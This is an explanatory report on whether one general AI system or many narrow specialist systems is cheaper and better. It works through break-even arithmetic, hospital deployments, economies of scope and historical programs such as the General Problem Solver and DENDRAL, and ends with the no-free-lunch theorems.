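# One human-level general AI system or many narrow ones: costs and benefits

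## What is being compared

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one thing, such as playing Go or finding a bleed on a brain scan. Others, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, attempt almost any task a user types. Since the 1950s, many researchers have wanted to build a machine with roughly the same range of abilities as a human adult, which people now usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). An alternative is to build many systems that each do one job well. This report compares how much the two approaches cost and how well they do the work. The economist Robin Hanson asked in 1997 when one general system would be cheaper.

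A hospital faces a small version of this choice when it needs help sorting patients by urgency, turning clinicians' notes into billing codes, reading scans and checking prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. It could buy four tools from four firms, or one assistant that all staff use for all four tasks.

Both kinds of product are on sale. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations of AI devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025. They came from 576 manufacturers and covered 17 specialty panels, though radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorizations from 2023 to 2025. The count can include an updated device twice, and authorization does not show that any hospital uses the device. On the general side, OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January.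 AdventHealth, a chain of more than 50 hospitals, is rolling it out to clinical, IT, finance and human resources departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals* noted that the launch announcement gave no details on how heavily hospitals use it. The uses that OpenAI lists are mostly work with text, such as discharge summaries, patient instructions and searches of the medical literature. They do not include reading scans, so a hospital that buys the assistant probably still needs a scan reader.

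The total cost has several parts. Fixed cost is what a developer spends on a system before anyone uses it. Serving cost is what each additional run costs. Integration cost is the expense of connecting separate systems, passing work between them and maintaining the links. With four tools, somebody has to get the scan result into the billing-code software. A single assistant avoids much of that work, but the hospital may be running a model large enough for many unrelated tasks, such as debugging software, every time it needs a billing code.

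A narrow system, or specialist, is designed, trained or tuned for one task or field. A general system handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a similar line in 2023. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it, their narrow systems perform clearly scoped tasks, such as generating images or predicting protein structures, while their general systems can also do things like learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. Their levels above zero run from G.1 (mastery of a single task, such as one game) through G.3 (competence in several different domains) to G.5 (the whole range of human cognitive work). Human-level breadth, meaning about a capable adult's competence at most of the tasks people do, is somewhere near G.4. A scale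 is more useful than a dividing line for counting costs, because a developer pays for each extra step of breadth and can stop at any of them.

### Three definitions of the general system

What would the fully general system be? Researchers and companies disagree, and the disagreement changes what one would have to pay for.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the individual person as their standard, defining an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They test ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and give each 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5, the newest model they tested,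 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A high total score can obscure such a gap, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

Their test leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out specialized know-how that employers pay for, because its subject is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They keep economic value separate because a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. They use another term, Replacement AI, for a system that would make human labor obsolete. Under their definition of human-level AI, the thing to be costed is a complete set of human faculties, including some with few buyers, such as telling which of two notes is higher. A system could score 100% without knowing any billing codes, so the hospital would have to teach it those,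 as it teaches a new employee.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition AGI is replacement labor, so its cost is naturally compared with wages. The wording doesn't exclude physical work, so the cost may include robots. It also doesn't require a single system, since "systems" is plural and a large enough collection of specialized ones might qualify. The definition is hard to apply, though. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that any test of it would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks, and also denies that humans are general. OpenAI may be less attached to the idea of AGI than it was, since *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the company's new principles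 as giving AGI less weight.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks depart from anything it had met before. Chollet would not count either kind of achievement as intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill at a task, and the resulting program may be useless for everything else. We can infer a general ability to learn from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer it from a chess program's skill.

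Systems can be ranked by how much novelty they can handle. An image classifier that sorts unfamiliar photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalization. A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered shows broad generalization. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new kinds of tasks, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no non-biological system that could do this.

Here the system being assessed is a learner, and the relevant measure is how much data, tuning and engineering time it takes to add another task. This matters most where there is a long tail of tasks, each too rare to justify its own tool. Chollet concedes that if people only want a task handled exactly as specified, performance on that task is the right measure, so a drug checker that never has to do anything else need not be intelligent.

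Suppose a company owned ten thousand specialist programs that ran without supervision and together did most paid work better than people. The collection would apparently meet the charter's definition. It might have very little intelligence by Chollet's standard, since the company's engineers did the learning. Its result on Hendrycks and colleagues' test would depend on whether the programs counted as one system and whether they together had all ten abilities.

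The same problem arises with existing models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to test whether several families of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric family, which includes the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not, and neither did Chollet's definition. The economic family could not settle the question without evidence that the systems had replaced workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, an estimate of what "AGI" would cost is of little use unless it specifies a definition.

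### Breadth, autonomy and unity

The charter also includes a second property, autonomy, which is how far a system pursues goals without human direction. Real systems often don't have high levels of both autonomy and breadth, but the two are easy to confuse because the imagined AGI does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a Waymo robotaxi A.4 because it drives without a human at the controls, but only G.2 for generality because it can only drive. They rate the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, G.3 for generality but A.2 for autonomy because a person has to start each task and check the result.

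A buyer can therefore have breadth without much autonomy. The hospital's assistant, for example, can draft letters for every department without sending any. So an argument against autonomous agents doesn't necessarily apply to broad systems. Some of the labor that people hope AGI will save can be saved only if nobody has to check its work. But some of the danger also comes from the lack of checking, since more autonomy means less frequent or weaker oversight, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out.

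A broad system may be a single model or a composed system, in which a router, a coordinator or a shared interface joins several specialized parts. Users may not be able to tell which kind they are using. ChatGPT for Healthcare looks like one assistant, but it combines a language model with a search of medical research and connections to the hospital's own policy documents. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should test such a system whole, with its built-in tools and modules, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings, the parts may be inseparable, and human brains have modules too. It acknowledges the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better tools around it.

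If we accept their rule, a good enough set of specialists behind a common interface is a general system. The question is then how to get breadth, whether by training one broad model or by doing the work of integrating narrow ones.

"Many" here means many different specialist systems, not many copies of one general system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, observes that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as today's language models do. Running those copies is a way of using one general system, and they share one fixed cost, whereas a thousand different specialists built from scratch would each have their own.

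### Specialists built on general models

In 2026 a specialist product is often an adapted general model, meaning that a developer has taken a system somebody else trained on broad data and tuned it for a field, or given it search, private data or instructions. OpenAI names Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI among the healthcare companies that build on its models. Products of this kind listen to consultations, write clinical notes and schedule appointments. To a hospital they are separate specialist tools, but they share much of their underlying fixed cost with each other and with ChatGPT. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that developers of regulated medical devices are also increasingly using foundation models, which are large models with many possible uses.

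The "general" option in the hospital's choice is also adapted. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians review over 600,000 model outputs, and it used their feedback in training the models behind its healthcare products. So the hospital is often choosing between two adaptations of similar models, one broader than the other. Purely narrow systems still exist, and some are excellent. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting protein structures.

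If a legal or medical product beats an unmodified general model, that is evidence for specializing at the last step of development. It is weak evidence against building the general model, because the product might not exist without one. To show that narrow development is better from start to finish, a system built without using a general model would have to win, and the comparison would have to include how much was spent on each side.

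General models can already do a great deal. Genewein and colleagues list work from 2026, including a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI also translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Even so, they do not call these models AGI, which they define as median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The first AGI would therefore be far better than most people at many things, and its price would also cover the abilities beyond human level.

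### Evidence that bears on the choice

No single kind of evidence can decide between one broad system and many narrow ones. Each answers a smaller question:

- Economic reasoning can identify the conditions under which one large fixed cost beats many small ones. It needs real figures before it can show which conditions hold.
- Mathematical results on learning can show whether breadth has to come at the expense of skill, at least under their assumptions.
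- Proposals for networks of separate AI services test whether the benefits of breadth require a single general agent.
- Brains show that a broad learner is physically possible and can run on little energy. How much evolution's reasons for producing one apply to engineers is open to argument.
- Training experiments compare one model that learns many tasks with separate models that learn one each. They are the most direct way to find out whether learning one task helps another (positive transfer) or harms it (negative transfer).
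- Tests of composed systems put a figure on integration, including the errors that creep in when one part hands work to the next.
- Head-to-head tests show whether a general model or a specialist product does a given job better today. They go out of date fast.
- Prices and usage records reveal what buyers choose when they spend their own money, though habit and marketing affect that too.
- Models of the whole economy can estimate how much extra output depends on automating nearly everything, and how much would come from automating the easy parts.
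- Surveys and position papers record where researchers think effort should go. They are better evidence of opinion than of cost.

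## When one general system is cheaper than many narrow ones

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Three days later Robin Hanson pointed out that a narrow system had won, in a post to the Extropians, a mailing list for future-technology enthusiasts, titled *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (Hanson, 1997). Hanson had no doubt that software would one day match the breadth of human skills, but asked how long the costs of generality might delay it.

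Hanson doubted the benefits of generality because people already have more of it than they can use. Almost anyone can learn a wide variety of things, yet many people spend all day on one narrow task and complain about it. Others leave promising careers out of boredom, or fight for promotion to a job with a broader view. If employers leave so much of their workers' breadth unused, they may not pay much for breadth in a machine.

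The costs were easier to see. Software that does many things runs more slowly, and programmers need longer to write, test and maintain it. It also needs common sense, and writing down that huge stock of everyday knowledge for a computer looked daunting. Hanson forecast that if people kept the most general reasoning and computers took the routine work, the boundary between them might move slowly, because people would also get better at general tasks, partly by using computers. If ways to speed up human brains then arrived soon enough, AI might never displace people from those tasks.

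The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (1997) replied the next day that Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, had reportedly taken a century of human labor without getting very far. But each person takes between 7 and 35 years to absorb the same tacit knowledge, and has to start from scratch. A finished knowledge base could be copied, though Broderick worried that identical copies might lead to dangerous conformity. Hanson answered that uploads, meaning software copies of human minds, would give people the same advantage. The question was then whether anyone would compile common sense before uploads appeared.

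Language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text that people wrote for other purposes, while nobody has yet uploaded a human mind. Hanson was still skeptical in 2019, when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* recorded his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks much too slow. But a larger, broader model still costs more to run, so one of the 1997 objections still holds. Broderick's copying argument concerns fixed cost and Hanson's point about speed concerns serving cost, so whether one general system is cheaper depends on how often people use it and for what.

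### The break-even point

Suppose that a general system already exists and can do a certain task. The task deserves its own tool when:

**yearly uses × (general serving cost − specialist serving cost) > the tool's yearly fixed cost + its yearly integration cost**

The left side is what the tool saves, and the right side is what it costs to have it. The yearly fixed cost is the cost of building the tool divided by the years it stays in use, plus yearly upkeep.

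As an illustration, a tool for billing codes might cost $250,000 a year, including integration. If each use costs 5 cents with the general system and half a cent with the tool, the tool saves 4.5 cents per use. It would therefore break even at about 5.6 million uses a year, or 15,000 a day. A large insurer might reach that volume, but a hospital that codes a few hundred visits a day would fall far short.

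These figures are invented but realistic. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, reported that validating one kidney-disease application and integrating it into clinical work cost $217,138. They estimated that extending it to every multihospital system in the United States would cost $38.8 million, about 180 times as much, because hospitals would repeat the same development and validation. Some of that cost would remain with a general model, since somebody would still have to check that it picked out the right patients. The right side of the formula should therefore include only costs that the general system avoids.

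At the September 2026 list prices in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026), the 5 cents buys 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of input to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 67,000 to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The specialist competes with the cheapest general model that does the task well enough, which may be far cheaper than the best one.

A specialist can be far cheaper to run without changing the break-even point much. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of claims that language models have replaced specialized ones, puts the language models' cost per prediction orders of magnitude higher. But a tool can save at most what the general system costs per use. Even if the billing tool cost nothing to run, its break-even point would fall only from 5.6 million uses to 5 million. A large cost ratio matters when volume is also high. An advertising platform that made a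 billion predictions a day at 5 cents each would spend $50 million a day.

Falling prices may also make a specialist tool not worth keeping within a year of building it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI costs, estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the general system's cost fell ninefold and the specialist's stayed the same, the saving would shrink to about 0.06 cents and the break-even point would rise to 450 million uses. If both costs fell ninefold, the break-even point would be 50 million uses.

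All this assumes that the general system already exists. If building it costs $1 billion a year, that equals the fixed cost of 4,000 narrow tools at $250,000 each. But the general system also costs more to run. With a million uses of each task a year, the extra running cost is $45,000 per task, so the system saves only $205,000 per task and must handle about 4,900 tasks to break even.

A billion dollars is more than any single training run had cost by July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions. But developers also pay for the research that leads up to a final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.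 Five billion dollars would pay for 20,000 of the illustrative tools. Later developers may pay much less, since they can copy what worked without repeating the failed experiments.

### When one system does the work better

So far both systems have done the work equally well. If they don't, the value of the specialist's better work (or minus the value of its worse work) belongs on the left side:

**yearly uses × (serving-cost saving + value of the difference in quality per use) > yearly fixed cost + yearly integration cost**

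One way to value quality is to multiply the difference in error rates by the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong billing code costs $20 to correct and the specialist makes one fewer mistake per hundred codes. Its extra accuracy is then worth 20 cents a use. Adding that to the 4.5 cents lowers the break-even point from 5.6 million uses to about 1 million. For the drug checker, suppose a missed interaction costs $10,000 on average and the specialist catches one more in every 10,000 prescriptions. Its extra accuracy is then worth $1 a use, and it breaks even at about 240,000 uses.

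The same term can rule a specialist out. If the general system's billing error rate is a quarter of a percentage point lower, the errors it avoids are worth 5 cents a use, which is more than the 4.5 cents the specialist saves. The specialist then loses money on every use, so no volume can justify it. When mistakes are expensive, small differences in accuracy outweigh large differences in running cost, so accuracy tests often matter more to the choice than price lists.

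### Universal chips, universal motors

Buyers of computer hardware have faced a similar choice for decades. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare two cases. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel instead designed a universal processor that software could adapt to calculators or other uses, and universal chips came to dominate computing. Around 1917 the Hamilton-Beach Company tried the same idea with electric motors. It sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that owners could attach to many hand-powered appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. The idea didn't last, and fans and blenders now have their own motors.

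Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference mainly to the pace of improvement. In their model, a buyer can have one specialized chip, which is fast but expensive, or spend the same money on a series of universal chips, each better than the last. Let *P*ₛ and *P*ᵤ be the starting performance of the specialized and universal chips, *r* the rate at which universal chips improve, and *T* the number of years that the series lasts. The specialized chip is the better buy when:

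***P*ₛ / *P*ᵤ ≥ (*e*^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)**

If a manufacturer makes only a few specialized chips, each must cover more of the fixed cost, which Thompson and Spanuth put at $30 million. This raises the price, lengthens *T*, and gives universal chips more time to catch up. When universal chips were improving 48% a year, from 2000 to 2004, a specialized chip ten times as fast needed a market of about 167,000 units. When improvement slowed to 8% a year, from 2008 to 2013, it needed only 27,000.

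I am somewhat suspicious of the exact thresholds, because with the formula's own inputs, 27,000 chips correspond to a *T* of about 46 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it carries over to AI. The running cost of language models at a fixed level of performance has been falling much faster than universal chips ever improved, so tools whose only advantage is lower running costs should be hard to sell now. Such tools would become more common if general models stopped improving.

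Switching costs would slow a move from narrow systems to a general one, or the reverse. Thompson and Spanuth assume that rewriting software for a specialized chip costs $11 per line, or about $1 million for a 100,000-line program. A hospital that has built its procedures around one type of system would similarly have to pay to change them.

### Economies of scope

Economies of scope exist when making two products together costs less than making them separately, or C(A and B) < C(A) + C(B). Koh and Raval (2025) explain in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* that such savings imply that the products share some input, such as a machine, a brand or a management team.

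All four of the hospital's tools need access to patient records, and most must handle clinicians' abbreviations. If $150,000 of each tool's $250,000 cost goes to this kind of work, four separate tools cost $1 million, but doing the work once for all four reduces the total to $550,000. A general model shares even more work, because its developer pays once for the knowledge of language and everyday facts that thousands of tasks need.

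Sharing doesn't always save much. Koh and Raval used surveys of large US manufacturers from the 1970s that separated each business line's own inputs from those shared across the firm. Two thirds of firms reported shared inputs. For business lines with shared inputs, shared spending on management and marketing was on average 270% higher than the line's own. Yet in their simulations, halving all shared inputs reduced the average firm's revenue by only 3.4%, partly because a business line can replace much of what it loses with its own inputs. The loss was larger for firms with ten or more lines (4.0%) than for firms with two or three (2.3%). A medical text tool probably depends much more on knowledge of English than a glass factory does on head-office management, so AI's economies of scope should be larger, but the manufacturing data can't be used to estimate their size.

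Companies can also share inputs across narrow systems without merging them. Meta runs hundreds of models that predict how people will respond to advertisements, and its engineers used to test each new technique on each model separately. With *n* models and *k* techniques, this took on the order of *n* × *k* rounds of tuning, or 15,000 for 300 models and 50 techniques. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) describes six shared templates that now cover all of these models. Engineers test a technique on a small representative set of models, add it to a template, and generate the individual models from that template, so the work grows roughly with *n* + *k* instead. Engineering time per model fell by 92%, and the new models predicted slightly better than the hand-tuned ones. Liu and colleagues rule out a single model for everything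 because the services have different speed requirements and hardware, and because some data must stay in particular places.

Other platforms have merged more. LinkedIn's researchers built one model that handles over 30 prediction tasks without separate tuning for each. Sanjabi and Firooz (2025) report in *360Brew* that it matched or beat the production systems in offline tests, though it was not yet in production. *OneModel* (2026) describes a single ranking model for recommendations, advertising and merchant services at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Its response time fell from 270 to 90 milliseconds even though the model grew, mainly because engineers reorganized how it runs. Three related services are much easier to merge than hundreds with conflicting constraints. All these systems are narrow by human standards, since they only rank things, so they show that the best amount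 of merging can stop well short of a general system.

### The long tail

Most of the tasks people bring to an AI system may be too rare for any of these savings to justify a dedicated tool. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, sorted about twelve weeks of ChatEHR queries into 849 clusters of medical tasks. Summaries made up 30% of queries and record review 28%.

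ChatEHR produced 23,633 responses in that time, an average of 28 per cluster, or roughly 120 a year. At Stanford's average of 16 cents a query, a tool that cost nothing to run would save about $20 a year for the average cluster. If 5,000 hospitals shared the tool and each used it as often as Stanford, they would use it about 600,000 times a year, still far below 5.6 million. The sorting was rough, as clinicians agreed with about three quarters of the assignments they checked. But even if there were really a tenth as many tasks, the tool would save Stanford only about $200 a year per task.

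Duke University's health system has a similar assistant, Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks over 11 months, with 46,485 distinct prompts. Many of those prompts must be the same request in different words, but users saved only 752 tasks for reuse. The estimated model bill for those 11 months was about $131,000, so a $250,000 tool could not have saved enough in running costs to cover its price, even if it had taken over every task.

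For frequent tasks, Stanford built seven automations in addition to the chat interface. Each is a fixed combination of instructions and data. One finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, and another looks for infections after surgery. Shah and colleagues found that automations work well when the instructions rarely change, the data are always the same kind, and staff can check the output against known answers. Saving on serving costs is rarely the reason to build them. Stanford's finance staff credit the transfer automation with over $2 million a year in extra revenue, because it frees beds for sicker patients. In the formula, that value belongs to the quality term.

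### Specialists made from general models

Stanford's automations also run on general language models. Starting from one makes a narrow system much cheaper to build, because the developer doesn't have to train it on language from scratch. If adaptation cut the illustrative tool's yearly cost from $250,000 to $20,000 and the saving stayed at 4.5 cents per use, the break-even point would fall from 5.6 million uses a year to about 440,000. But an adapted model of the same size may not be cheaper to run, so the developer usually needs a smaller one to get that saving.

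Distillation is one way to make it. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to find out when distillation saves computing. Distillation beat ordinary training if the teacher already existed or would have other uses, and if the student's training budget stayed below a limit that depended on the student's size. Ordinary training was better if the developer needed just one student and had to train a teacher first. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student.

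The students in these experiments were small general language models, so the result may not apply exactly to a billing tool. But the cost structure is the same, because a teacher is expensive to build and worth the expense when many students use it. Cheap adaptation therefore makes more specialists worth building and strengthens the case for building the general model they come from.

### Why a mixture should be cheapest

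Now imagine an economy with 10 very common tasks and 10,000 rare ones. People do each common task 100 million times a year and each rare one 100,000 times. The costs are the same as before: $250,000 a year for each tool and $1 billion for the general system, plus half a cent per use for a tool and 5 cents for the general system.

| Arrangement | Fixed and integration cost | Serving cost | Yearly total |
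|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist for every task | $2,502.5 million | $10 million | $2,512.5 million |
| The general system for everything | $1,000 million | $100 million | $1,100 million |
| Specialists for the 10 common tasks, the general system for the rest | $1,002.5 million | $55 million | $1,057.5 million |

The mixture is cheapest, though most of the saving comes from using the general system for the rare tasks. Adding the ten specialists saves only another $42.5 million. Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, because once the general system exists, choosing the cheaper option for each task can't cost more than using the general system for all of them. The example adds a prediction that both types will remain in use, with specialists doing the common tasks and the general system doing the rare ones.

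The prediction fails if there aren't enough rare tasks. With these figures, the general system needs about 4,100 of them to cover its fixed cost, and with only 3,000 it would be cheaper to build a tool for each. The prediction also fails if tools become very cheap. At $5,000 a year, a tool would need only about 110,000 uses, so the rare tasks in the example would almost justify their own tools. AI that writes software could lower costs that far, but if that AI is a general system, someone still has to pay for it.

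Specialist systems disappear if general systems become as cheap to run and at least as accurate. They are used more if general systems are too slow for a service, or if the law keeps data where a general system can't access it. A hospital's choice depends more on the price it pays than on the developer's cost. A general-system developer with little competition can charge a large markup, which would push buyers toward specialist systems that cost society more overall.

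Integration costs may grow faster than they do in the formula. If every tool has to exchange data with every other, 4 tools need 6 connections and 40 tools need 780. A shared interface could reduce that to 40, but somebody has to build and maintain it. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If learning one task makes a model better or worse at another, training one model on many tasks changes the quality term for every task.

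The alternative to a general system on a rare task is often a person, as Hanson assumed in 1997. Shah and colleagues assume that each ChatEHR query, which costs 16 cents, saves 10 minutes of a physician's time, worth $20. Checking uses some of that time, since the average summary contained 2.33 claims that the record didn't support. But even one minute saved is worth $2 at Stanford's rate, over twelve times the cost of a query. A randomized trial at Duke provides better evidence of time savings. In it, Scout cut the time that clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%. For searching patient records, at least, some work has already shifted from people to machines, a change that Hanson expected to happen slowly.

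## Whether breadth must cost skill

If a system had to get worse at each task as it took on more of them, a general system could be a worse choice than many narrow ones even if it cost almost nothing to run. Some researchers have argued that this trade-off is unavoidable, at first from experience with programs in the 1950s and 1960s and later from mathematics.

### Why general methods looked weak

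In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in logic. In GPS they separated the procedure for solving problems from the description of any particular task, so that one procedure could handle many tasks.

The procedure was means-ends analysis. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) illustrates it with a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The program compares the current situation with the goal and finds that the biggest difference is 2,000 miles. It picks flying as the action that best reduces that difference. The traveler has no ticket and isn't at an airport, so the program treats each obstacle as a smaller problem and works on it the same way.

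The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved a variety of puzzles, but a programmer first had to decide which facts and actions were relevant, which is often the hard part of solving a problem. GPS could also keep working on smaller and smaller subproblems without checking whether they still served the original goal.

In 1969 Newell described "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power", where power meant how often and how efficiently the method solves problems. A method can exploit each extra condition in a problem, but it can't rely on a condition if it also has to work without it. Bennett and Dietterich illustrate this with simple algebra in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*. To solve x + 3 = 10, a program could try every whole number until one fits. If a programmer rearranges the equation first, the program only has to produce 7. The first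 program can solve many other equations if someone changes the test, while the second is instant but can only answer 7.

AI researchers call all-purpose procedures such as means-ends analysis "weak methods", but *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) suggests that they may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

### DENDRAL and the value of knowledge

DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, illustrates the trade-off between breadth and skill. Chemists gave it a mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments that a molecule breaks into under an electron beam. The program listed every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms, predicted the spectrum each would produce, and ranked the arrangements by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one. This method worked for any molecule in the program's range, but there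 were too many candidates and each test took a lot of computation.

The developers therefore added sets of rules, called specialists, for particular chemical families. These rules used clues in the spectrum to rule out most structures before the search began. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg estimated that for amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, the rules were as much as 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods. At that ratio, a problem that takes half a second with the rules would take about four hours without them.

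In a note in Stanford's archive, Feigenbaum later described the paper as the first publication of the lesson that "knowledge is power". The results also suggest that much of the program's power came from the data it was given. One amine with 20 carbon atoms had 14,715,813 possible structures, and the rules for reading its mass spectrum left 1,284,792. Only one remained once the program also had data from a second instrument, which showed how many methyl groups the molecule contained. The program still needed rules to interpret those data.

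Feigenbaum and colleagues still saw value in general methods. They discussed the "big switch" hypothesis, which holds that a general problem solver is just a collection of specialists with a switch that selects the right one. DENDRAL had such a switch, but when no specialist covered a molecule, the switch defaulted to a general procedure. They thought this default was perhaps the switch's most important position. They also wrote a program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to produce new specialists automatically.

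They compared this arrangement to Simon's account of organizations, which develop standard procedures for frequent decisions and use general problem solving for the rest. The break-even formula leads to the same mixture. It also shows a limit of Newell's trade-off, which applies to a single method, but one system can contain many.

The DENDRAL team sought generality by automating how a program acquires specialized knowledge, as Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recount in *DENDRAL*. Today's language models do this on a much larger scale, since a single training process gives them specific knowledge of thousands of fields. The choice between a general program and a knowledgeable one was starker when people had to write every rule by hand.

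### Knowledge for unexpected situations

By the 1980s companies were using thousands of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one kind of problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to do many useful tasks competently. They also thought these systems were brittle, performing well until a case fell outside their rules and then failing badly. For example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a rusty car had measles.

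According to the Breadth Hypothesis, acting intelligently in an unexpected situation often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant field. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general knowledge of electronics, think of electricity as water in pipes, or switch the device off and on again. If this is right, breadth is part of skill, at least in cases that a narrow tool's designers did not foresee.

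The hypothesis also bears on the difficulty of connecting narrow systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that attempts to connect hundreds of expert systems had failed because each one simplified the world in its own way. Their example is a program that schedules machines in a factory. If somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, a person realizes that the machine can still hold large parts but that small ones might fall through. The scheduling program represents the machine only as available or unavailable, so it has nothing useful to pass on to other programs. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that connecting many such systems would require nearly all the knowledge that people share.

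They admitted that they had less evidence for the value of breadth than for that of specialized knowledge, so they called breadth a hypothesis rather than a principle. Lenat was already building Cyc, the hand-entry project that Broderick later discussed, and they expected it to need under a million items, about $50 million and two centuries of labor. They thought that learning would not work until a program had a large store of knowledge, and they mocked the hope that a big enough neural network would be enough. The success of language models suggests that they were right about the need for common knowledge but wrong about how to get it.

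### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to offer a much stronger argument against breadth. Suppose a program has to sort inputs into two classes. It sees the correct labels for some of the inputs and predicts the others. Its error is the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If we average this error over every possible way of labeling the inputs, and give each labeling equal weight, then:

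**average error on unseen inputs = 1/2, for every learning algorithm**

The proof is that, for any unseen input, exactly half of the labelings that agree with the training data put that input in one class and half put it in the other. Any prediction is therefore right in half of them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each morning someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares two prediction rules. One always predicts T, and the other predicts T on the first day and then repeats the previous day's result.

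| History | Mistakes by "always T" | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Both rules make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. The same is true of all 128 possible rules, even the rule of always predicting the opposite of yesterday.

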